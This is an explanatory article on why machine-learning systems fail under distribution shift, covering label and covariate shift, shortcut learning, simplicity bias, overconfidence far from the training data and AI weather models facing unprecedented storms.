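# Brittleness of learned AI systems under novel situations and distribution shift

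## What is distribution shift, and why does a good test score not guard against it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. It occurs when a hospital installs software built on another hospital's X-rays, when spammers change their wording, or when a cleaning robot moves from a factory to an office. Some systems still perform well after such a shift, but others are brittle, which means they perform much worse after a change that a competent person would handle. Developers usually test a system before release on examples they kept out of training. A brittle system can still get an excellent score on this test because those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so the score doesn't measure performance on different data.

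### Training, testing and the shared distribution

Most of these systems learn from examples. A developer collects pairs, each made up of an input x (a chest X-ray, say) and the correct answer or label y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The developer also picks a family of adjustable rules, today usually a neural network, which is a large formula whose output depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the loss, a number for how bad each answer is. The average loss of a rule f over the n training examples is its empirical risk:

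(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The developer wants to keep the expected error, or risk, low. This is the average loss over every case the same source could produce, including those nobody collected. Training error is a poor guide to risk because a rule can reach zero training error by memorising the examples. Developers therefore use a test set, a batch of labelled examples that plays no part in training. If the rule gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, chance will seldom have moved that score more than half a percentage point from the rule's accuracy on all images from the same source.

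The guarantee holds only if training examples, test examples and future cases are all independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, p(x, y), which specifies how often each input occurs together with each label. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) notes that most machine-learning research, theoretical and empirical, assumes this. In a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sara Beery called the assumption "never true in the real world", partly because the world keeps changing after data collection ends.

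Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their data and splitting it at random. This hides the effect of distribution shift, because the same hospitals, cameras and weeks appear in both the training and test sets. Beery warned that the resulting scores are often far too optimistic. They measure in-distribution performance, meaning performance on data from the same source as the training data. Adding more test examples from that source does not measure out-of-distribution performance, which is performance on data from a different source.

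A startup that appears in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, ran into exactly this. It was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from patients was easy to get and blood from healthy older men was not, so the company asked university students to donate. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and a random test split would have confirmed it. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, and real patients arriving at a clinic would not differ so conveniently. (Why training so readily settles on such shortcuts is a matter for the next section.)

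### Covariate, label and concept shift

If the distribution can change in any way at all, we can learn nothing about the new setting from old data. In the textbook's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The photographs look the same as before, so no one could detect the change from them or from the old labels. Researchers therefore assume that only part of p(x, y) changes and the rest stays fixed.

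In covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change, but p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is used on cartoons, which look unlike anything in the training data but should still be labelled as cats and dogs. Amos Storkey gives a medical example in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk that goes with a given smoking habit. A model that had captured that risk correctly for every habit would still be correct after the ban. Covariate shift is a danger to models that are only roughly right, and right mainly where the training data were plentiful.

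In label shift, the proportions of the labels, p(y), change, while the typical appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. This fits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that seasons, public health campaigns and demographic change all alter disease rates. Developers can also cause label shift through their choice of training data. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital cases. Label shift can also change p(y|x), but only because p(y) has changed. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak because pneumonia is more common then.

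Concept shift is a change in what counts as the right label for an input. For example, the same soft drink has different everyday names in different regions of the United States. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. According to Dive into Deep Learning, after a drastic change it is hard to do much better than collecting new labels and training from scratch. When the change is gradual, developers can instead fine-tune the existing model, which means continuing to train it on a smaller amount of new data.

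### A medical test in two populations

Label shift is the easiest of these to follow in numbers. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who are not). Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, worked through this case for airport screening. Per 1,000 travellers:

| | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
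|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 10 |
| Correct positives | 90 | 9 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The fourth row follows from Bayes' theorem. With π for the proportion of people who are ill,

share of positives that are correct = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

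and for π = 0.01 this gives 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%. The test itself has not changed between the columns, and neither has its overall accuracy. Someone who watched only the accuracy would see 90% in both places and miss the fact that a positive result, worth a coin toss in one population, is wrong eleven times out of twelve in the other.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed why sensitivity and specificity hold steady in such a case. A fixed rule's output depends only on the input, so if ill and healthy people each look the same as before, the rule flags the same fraction of each group. The results can therefore be corrected without new labels. If π is the fraction of patients who are ill, the overall rate of positives must equal 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (rate of positives − 0.1) / 0.8. A clinic that sees 108 positives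 in 1,000 can infer that about 1% of its patients are ill and reinterpret its results accordingly.

The calculation is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* cautions that they can vary with how common a disease is, because of the study's design or the population tested. If a faulty scanner had caused the rise in positives, the same formula would give a precise but wrong estimate of the disease rate.

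Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in 2020. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained of too many. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false.

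Not every change in a hospital causes a detectable shift in its data. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks blood for heart damage, the monitoring system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* detected no shift. It did detect one at another hospital when the number of certain other blood tests changed.

### A ceiling on the error in a new setting

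Ben-David and colleagues asked when a rule trained in one setting can be expected to work in another. Their answer, for problems with two possible labels, is an inequality. Call the old setting S and the new one T, and let h be any rule in the family H that the developer is considering. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus a distance between the two settings, plus the error of the best single rule for both.

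The distance d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on inputs from the old setting and how often they disagree on inputs from the new. If two rules agreed on nearly every photograph but disagreed on half the cartoons, d would be large, and photographs would give a developer almost no basis for choosing between the rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule in H can achieve.

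The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in T.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement in T exceeds their disagreement in S by at most ½ d(S, T).
3. In the old setting, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

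Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms make λ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier has a test error of 5%, that half the distance is 10 percentage points and that λ is 4 percentage points. Its error in the new setting is then at most 19%. The true error may be well below that, since the inequality gives only an upper limit. But a test set drawn from the old setting estimates only the 5%. Measuring the distance requires inputs from both settings, though not labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones; the better it succeeds, the further apart the settings are. Estimating λ is harder because it includes an error rate in the new setting, which can't be measured without correct labels from that setting. A developer may have neither the inputs nor the labels before release.

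Ben-David and colleagues mostly expect λ to be small because people broadly agree about, for instance, what is spam. The overnight swap of cats and dogs breaks that agreement. The inputs are identical, so d is zero. But a rule that was right 95% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. Every rule's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%, so λ equals 1 and the ceiling allows any error. A very flexible family of rules can also make the ceiling useless, since it is more likely to contain a pair that agrees on the old inputs and disagrees on the new ones. For large neural networks, the inequality is therefore more useful for showing what a developer needs to know than for calculating a number.

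### From survey statistics to AI safety

Economists were correcting for unrepresentative samples in the 1970s, but modern work on covariate shift usually starts with *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The paper deals with surveys and experiments whose inputs are distributed differently from those of the whole population. Shimodaira weighted each example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the population to its frequency in the sample, so each member of a group that makes up 10% of the sample but 20% of the population counts twice.

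Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, these weights are best when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation. If the model is correct, equal weights are best. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on which part of the curve matters, whereas a model with the right shape fits everywhere. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the old setting, such as cartoons when the old data were all photographs, because the ratio is infinite and there are no old examples of them to weight.

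Machine-learning researchers took up the subject at a 2006 workshop, which led to the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) later listed distribution shift among five practical research problems in preventing accidents. Much of the paper concerns agents, systems that choose actions and so influence what they encounter next. An agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's reward, a numerical score for the results of its actions.

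"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a cleaning robot, which in this case has learned its job on factory floors. In an office, it might use chemicals that are far too harsh, or try to wash a pet, which it has never seen before, with soap. Because an agent acts on its mistakes, people may have less chance to catch them than they would with a classifier that only displays a wrong label.

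Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in a new setting to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They were wary of methods that assume covariate shift, because nobody can test that assumption without labels from the new setting, and a system that relies on it may fail silently. They wrote that most machine learning comes with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that assures good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. Later work has divided the problem more finely. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), for example, matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

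Deploying a system can itself cause distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts approving loans on that basis, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy than before. The model's test score could still have been accurate when the lender adopted it.

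## Why do systems trained on finite data learn rules that fail elsewhere?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. Some of the animals are lying down or half hidden, and the best rule based on shape is right 90% of the time. With these invented figures, the two rules do as follows when the backgrounds change:

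| | Same source as the training data | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training lowers the average loss on the training photographs, and by that measure the background rule is better. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the photographs, and the background rule is right in about two-thirds of those. Combining the rules therefore can't improve on following the background every time. The background rule would also score 95% on a test set split at random from the same photographs, which would support the choice.

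*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

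In the table, the shortcut is more accurate than the shape rule on the training data, so any learner that optimizes only for accuracy will use the shortcut. But people can nearly always tell a cow from a camel by its shape. If a perfect shape rule is available, accuracy alone does not explain why a network would rely on the grass.

### Many rules with the same score

Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and the shape rule is perfect too. Both rules score 100%, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many rules that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one it returns can depend on details that the developer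 chose for convenience or left to chance.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by location, although shape would have worked just as well in training. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

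Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Here β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 fit equally well. But in the same model, 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak if D = 1, and 30% if D = 10.

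To look for underspecification in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

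How much a model relies on a particular shortcut can vary in the same way. The team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

However, chance differences between the copies of ResNet-50 explain only a few points of variation. All 50 copies lost more than 50 points on the pixelated images. Those images still contained useful information, since a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection averaged 55.5% on them. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed also samples only a small part of the possible rules. Such large losses across so many runs suggest that training does not choose at random among the rules that fit the training data.

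### Simple features and conspicuous ones

The runs may share a simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that fits the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to do as well as possible with that feature, fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If every cow weighed more than every camel, one cut on the weight scale would separate them, but if the weights fell into five alternating bands of cows and camels, a rule would need four cuts.

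Shah and colleagues then joined pairs of small pictures into single images. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. A network could classify 95.4% of the images correctly from the photographs alone. Yet four standard networks trained on the joined images learned to use only the digits. Shuffling the photographs among the images had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, whereas shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

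In another experiment, the simple feature needed a single cut but could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features needed six cuts and was always right. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% on the test set. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and scored about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. This resembles a version of the cow problem in which the shape rule is always right. The networks could learn the better rule, but they did not learn it when an easier one was available.

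Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to contain a sharp contrast between simple and complex features, which natural images may lack. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier studies had used such semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They defined features for networks with a single layer of units between input and output.

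There is also evidence from real medical images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue: an ordinary colour image of stained tissue and an infrared image with ten channels of chemical information. Accuracy on new patients was 83.9% with the stained images but only 76.4% with the infrared ones. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, since networks trained on artificial stained images made from them reached 83.2%.

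Oh and colleagues next removed all spatial detail by reducing each infrared image to its average chemical signature, then retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by less than half a point, compared with more than 20 points for networks trained on stained images treated the same way. The infrared networks had therefore gained almost nothing from the shape and texture of the tissue. The accuracy figures are uncertain by four or five points either way, but the gap was clearer on a separate measure of how well the networks ranked tumours above healthy tissue, at 90.8% against 83.0%.

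A feature's size, as well as its simplicity, affects how much a network relies on it. In most photographs of a cow, for example, the field takes up more of the picture than the cow. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They made images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on it too much, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

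They found a similar effect with photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, but the networks still relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting.

Hermann and colleagues also worked out how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide two-layer network, using several approximations. Let a be the strength with which a feature appears in the input. Let μ be the distance from the feature's average in one class to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

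a × μ

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong in the input. This result is for a network of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The imbalance disappears in a purely linear network. In experiments, adding more layers increased the imbalance.

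### How gradient descent takes up the background

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed that a classifier can rely on the background even in an easy problem, where shape always identifies the class, a straight boundary can separate the classes by shape, and the background is sometimes misleading. They identified two causes, which they called statistical and geometric skews.

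The statistical skew comes from how often each combination of animal and background occurs. The simplest version has only two features. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape feature always equals y, while the background feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The classifier computes

total = s × shape + b × background

and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Both weights, s and b, start at zero. Training lowers the exponential loss, exp(−y × total), which is large for a confident wrong answer and nearly zero for a confident right one. Averaged over the data, this is

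p × exp(−s − b) + (1 − p) × exp(−s + b)

The first term comes from animals on their usual background and the second from the exceptions. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the slope:

rate of change of s = p × exp(−s − b) + (1 − p) × exp(−s + b)

rate of change of b = p × exp(−s − b) − (1 − p) × exp(−s + b)

At the start, every exponential equals 1, so the shape weight grows at rate 1 and the background weight at rate p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With p = 0.95, the background's rate is 0.9, so it gains weight almost as fast as the shape, even though the shape alone would give a perfect score.

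As b grows, the usual cases pull it up less and the exceptions pull it down more. It levels off where the two terms in its equation balance, at b = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.47 here. The shape weight, s, keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because the loss and its slopes are now close to zero. After a long training time t, s is roughly ln t plus a constant, so the ratio of b to s shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. The ratio is about 24% at t = 1,000 and still about 11% at t = 1,000,000.

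This classifier would still recognise a camel on ordinary grass, because s is always larger than b. At t = 1,000, it would fail only if the grass were more than four times as vivid as any in the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same slow rate holds for a broader class of linear problems. They also tested neural networks on images with an added cue. In one training set, the cue agreed with the label in half of the images. In the other, they repeated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. This added no new images, but it made the networks more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

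The geometric skew arises because some animals have shapes that are harder to recognise than others. With enough training, a linear classifier of this kind approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gets every training example right by a fixed margin. Larger training sets tend to need larger weights, probably because they contain more unusual examples. A rule based only on shape has to classify all of these correctly, which takes more total weight than using the background for most animals and shape for the few on the wrong background.

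Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that when the background feature takes the values 1 and −1, the background weight is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.01, this weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background lowers an animal's margin by at least 1.6. An animal that the classifier got right by a margin of 1 is then misclassified. Longer training cannot fix this, because training converges to the max-margin classifier.

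### A proof that the shortcut comes first

These derivations are for linear classifiers. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a two-layer ReLU network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time.

Each input in the problem is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network must learn to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

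Early in training, the weights for the third number and those for the XOR pattern can both grow exponentially. But the third number gets an initial push roughly √d times larger, and it soon determines nearly all of the network's answers. Since most of these answers are right, most examples have a small loss and contribute little to further updates, so the XOR weights almost stop growing. The network ends up right on nearly all the ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all the exceptions, even though it has seen enough data to have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

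The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified model with one unit, XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut when exceptions make up 1% of the data as when they make up 10%. So a network that learns the shortcut first can still learn XOR later, but it may need many exceptions or a long training run.

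Larger image networks seem to spread a shortcut across their layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some parts of a network on images with a misleading cue and other parts on images without it. No single part accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and the later layers mostly by losing features that would have been useful when the cue was absent.

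### Simplicity and successful generalisation

Simplicity bias must also have some benefit. Large networks are flexible enough to memorise randomly labelled data, so something must explain why they usually learn rules that work on new examples instead. Several researchers had proposed simplicity bias as the explanation, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a standard result to show why it helps on familiar data. Measure the length of a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it in some fixed code, and suppose that training returns the shortest rule that fits all n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

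(length × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.72%, with 95% confidence. This is because there are few short rules, at most 2ᵏ with a length of k bits or less. A rule with a high error rate is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck, and with so few candidates, it is unlikely that even one such rule would.

The guarantee applies to any short rule that fits the training data, whether or not the developer intended it. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training data but has a shorter description. The guarantee for data from the same source is therefore stronger for the shortcut than for the intended rule.

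One example is a system that must accept strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data contain only strings of up to four digits, the only correct strings are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data perfectly and can be shorter than a rule that compares the number of 0s and 1s. But the list rule rejects 000111, which the system should accept.

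Yang and colleagues observed a similar failure when they trained small networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One network received all the earlier steps as input, while another received only the current subproblem. Both were 99.6% accurate on the longest calculations in the training range. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than those, the network given all the steps fell to 24.5%, while the other scored 99.3%. The extra text contained patterns that had predicted the answer only in shorter calculations.

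Simplicity bias can hurt performance even on familiar data. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the networks that relied on a 95% rule lost accuracy without any distribution shift. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also harm some groups, even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

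The definition by Yang and colleagues covers only shortcuts that fit the training data perfectly, which leaves out the background rule with its 5% of errors. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, allow for imperfect rules by treating learning as a problem of data compression. In their account, training selects the rule with the lowest total cost:

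length of the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of training examples. The extra bits are how many more bits it takes to encode the labels with this rule's predictions than with the true probabilities. A rule that often makes confident mistakes needs many extra bits.

The invented figures below illustrate this with wildlife camera photographs. The third rule also identifies the camera that took each picture and uses the mix of animals usually seen there.

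| Rule | Length in bits | Extra bits per photograph | Total for 1,000 photographs | Total for 50,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.30 | **400** | 15,100 | 300,100 |
| Shape | 1,100 | 0.10 | 1,200 | **6,100** | 101,100 |
| Shape and camera | 11,100 | 0.05 | 11,150 | 13,600 | **61,100** |

With fewer than 5,000 photographs, the background rule gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data. Between 5,000 and 200,000, the shape rule gives the shortest total because it shortens the description of the data by more than its own extra length. Beyond 200,000, a rule that depends on the individual cameras gives the shortest total, but it may fail when someone installs a new camera. Simplicity bias therefore causes the failure in small datasets but prevents it in medium-sized ones, where it keeps out the more complicated camera rule. Marty and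 colleagues call this bias a "double-edged sword". They tested the account on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks moved between rules in the predicted order. It is not yet known whether the same calculation can predict such changes in ordinary photographs.

This account also clarifies when more data will help. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule needs no extra bits to handle exceptions, and more photographs of the same kind will not shorten the shape rule. This fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. Photographs of cows on sand would force the background rule to use extra bits. Weakening the preference for short rules would not add those bits, and it could let in the longer rules that memorise examples or cameras.

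## What does a network do with inputs far from its training data, and can it tell?

Training corrects a network's answers only on the training examples. The network still produces an answer for any other input, however strange, usually with a confidence score. Researchers have described cases where confidence climbs towards 100% as inputs get further from the training data, and others where the output drifts towards a constant and often cautious answer. Which of these happens depends largely on how the input differs from the training data.

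### Why confidence can approach certainty

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a ReLU network this gap grows without limit as an input moves outwards from zero in almost any fixed direction. The argument goes as follows.

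1. As long as no ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing its input on, the network only multiplies and adds, so every score is a linear function of the input.
2. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with flat sides and no dents.
3. A straight line that leaves such a region cannot re-enter it. An input moving outwards in a fixed direction therefore crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region for good.
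4. In that last region, every score changes at a constant rate. The class with the fastest-growing score pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance.

The proof assumes that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network. Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance:

| Distance | Score gap | Confidence |
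|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network extends a straight line into a region where it has no examples, so its answer at distance 20 has no more evidence to support it than its answer at distance 2.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, known as the temperature. The network still becomes overconfident, but farther out: with a temperature of 10, the network in the table reaches 99.995% confidence at distance 200 instead of 20. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, an older design, give all classes about equal probability far from the training data. Each score in these networks is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade to zero with distance.

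Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To see what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, both networks were still more than 95% confident about nearly all of the noise images.

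### Why outputs can drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency in networks trained on eight datasets of images and text. The larger the shift from the training data, the closer a network's outputs came to a single constant answer. They tested the networks on inputs such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in another country. Much as Ben-David and colleagues did, they measured the size of each shift by how well a second classifier could tell the new inputs from the old ones.

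That constant was roughly the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the proportion of each class in the training data, or 10% each if there are ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. After training, a layer's weights respond strongly to a small set of feature combinations that were common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together produce something close to the best constant answer. For a simplified kind of ReLU network, they proved that the output becomes small if the features fall outside a narrow set of directions. They hypothesize that the features of unfamiliar inputs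 usually do, and their measurements support this.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different changes. Hein and colleagues keep an input's pattern fixed and increase its strength, so the units that respond to it respond more and more strongly. A sensor reading a thousand times larger than normal is more like this case. In most of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the pattern changes while the values stay in their usual range, which is more like showing the network a cartoon of a cow.

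Even in the second case, the drift may not go very far. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained was on average 94.9% confident about ordinary test photographs and 80.0% confident about pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. That 80.0% is still far above the constant answer's confidence of around 10%.

One exception is images altered on purpose to fool a network, which can produce stronger signals than normal images. Another appeared when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces. A network that estimated age moved away from the constant answer and predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a shortcut can keep a network confident about an unfamiliar input that contains the cue it relies on. For example, a classifier that uses grass to recognize cows might confidently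 label a sofa on a lawn as a cow.

Nor is the constant answer always cautious. If 95% of the training photographs show cows, it is "cow" with 95% confidence.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model predicts quantities that can fall outside the range of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to predict the next six. It was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

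Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every snapshot in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and this threshold corresponds roughly to Category 3 and above. The filter removed about a quarter of the data. To check whether any failure was due simply to having less data, they made another training set by removing a random quarter while keeping all the strong cyclones. They made two more sets by removing strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set and on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

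| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms strengthen, though somewhat too little |
| Random quarter removed | About as good as with everything |
| All strong cyclones removed | Storms stay much too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from one basin | Storms in that basin strengthen, many to Category 5, but less accurately than with everything |

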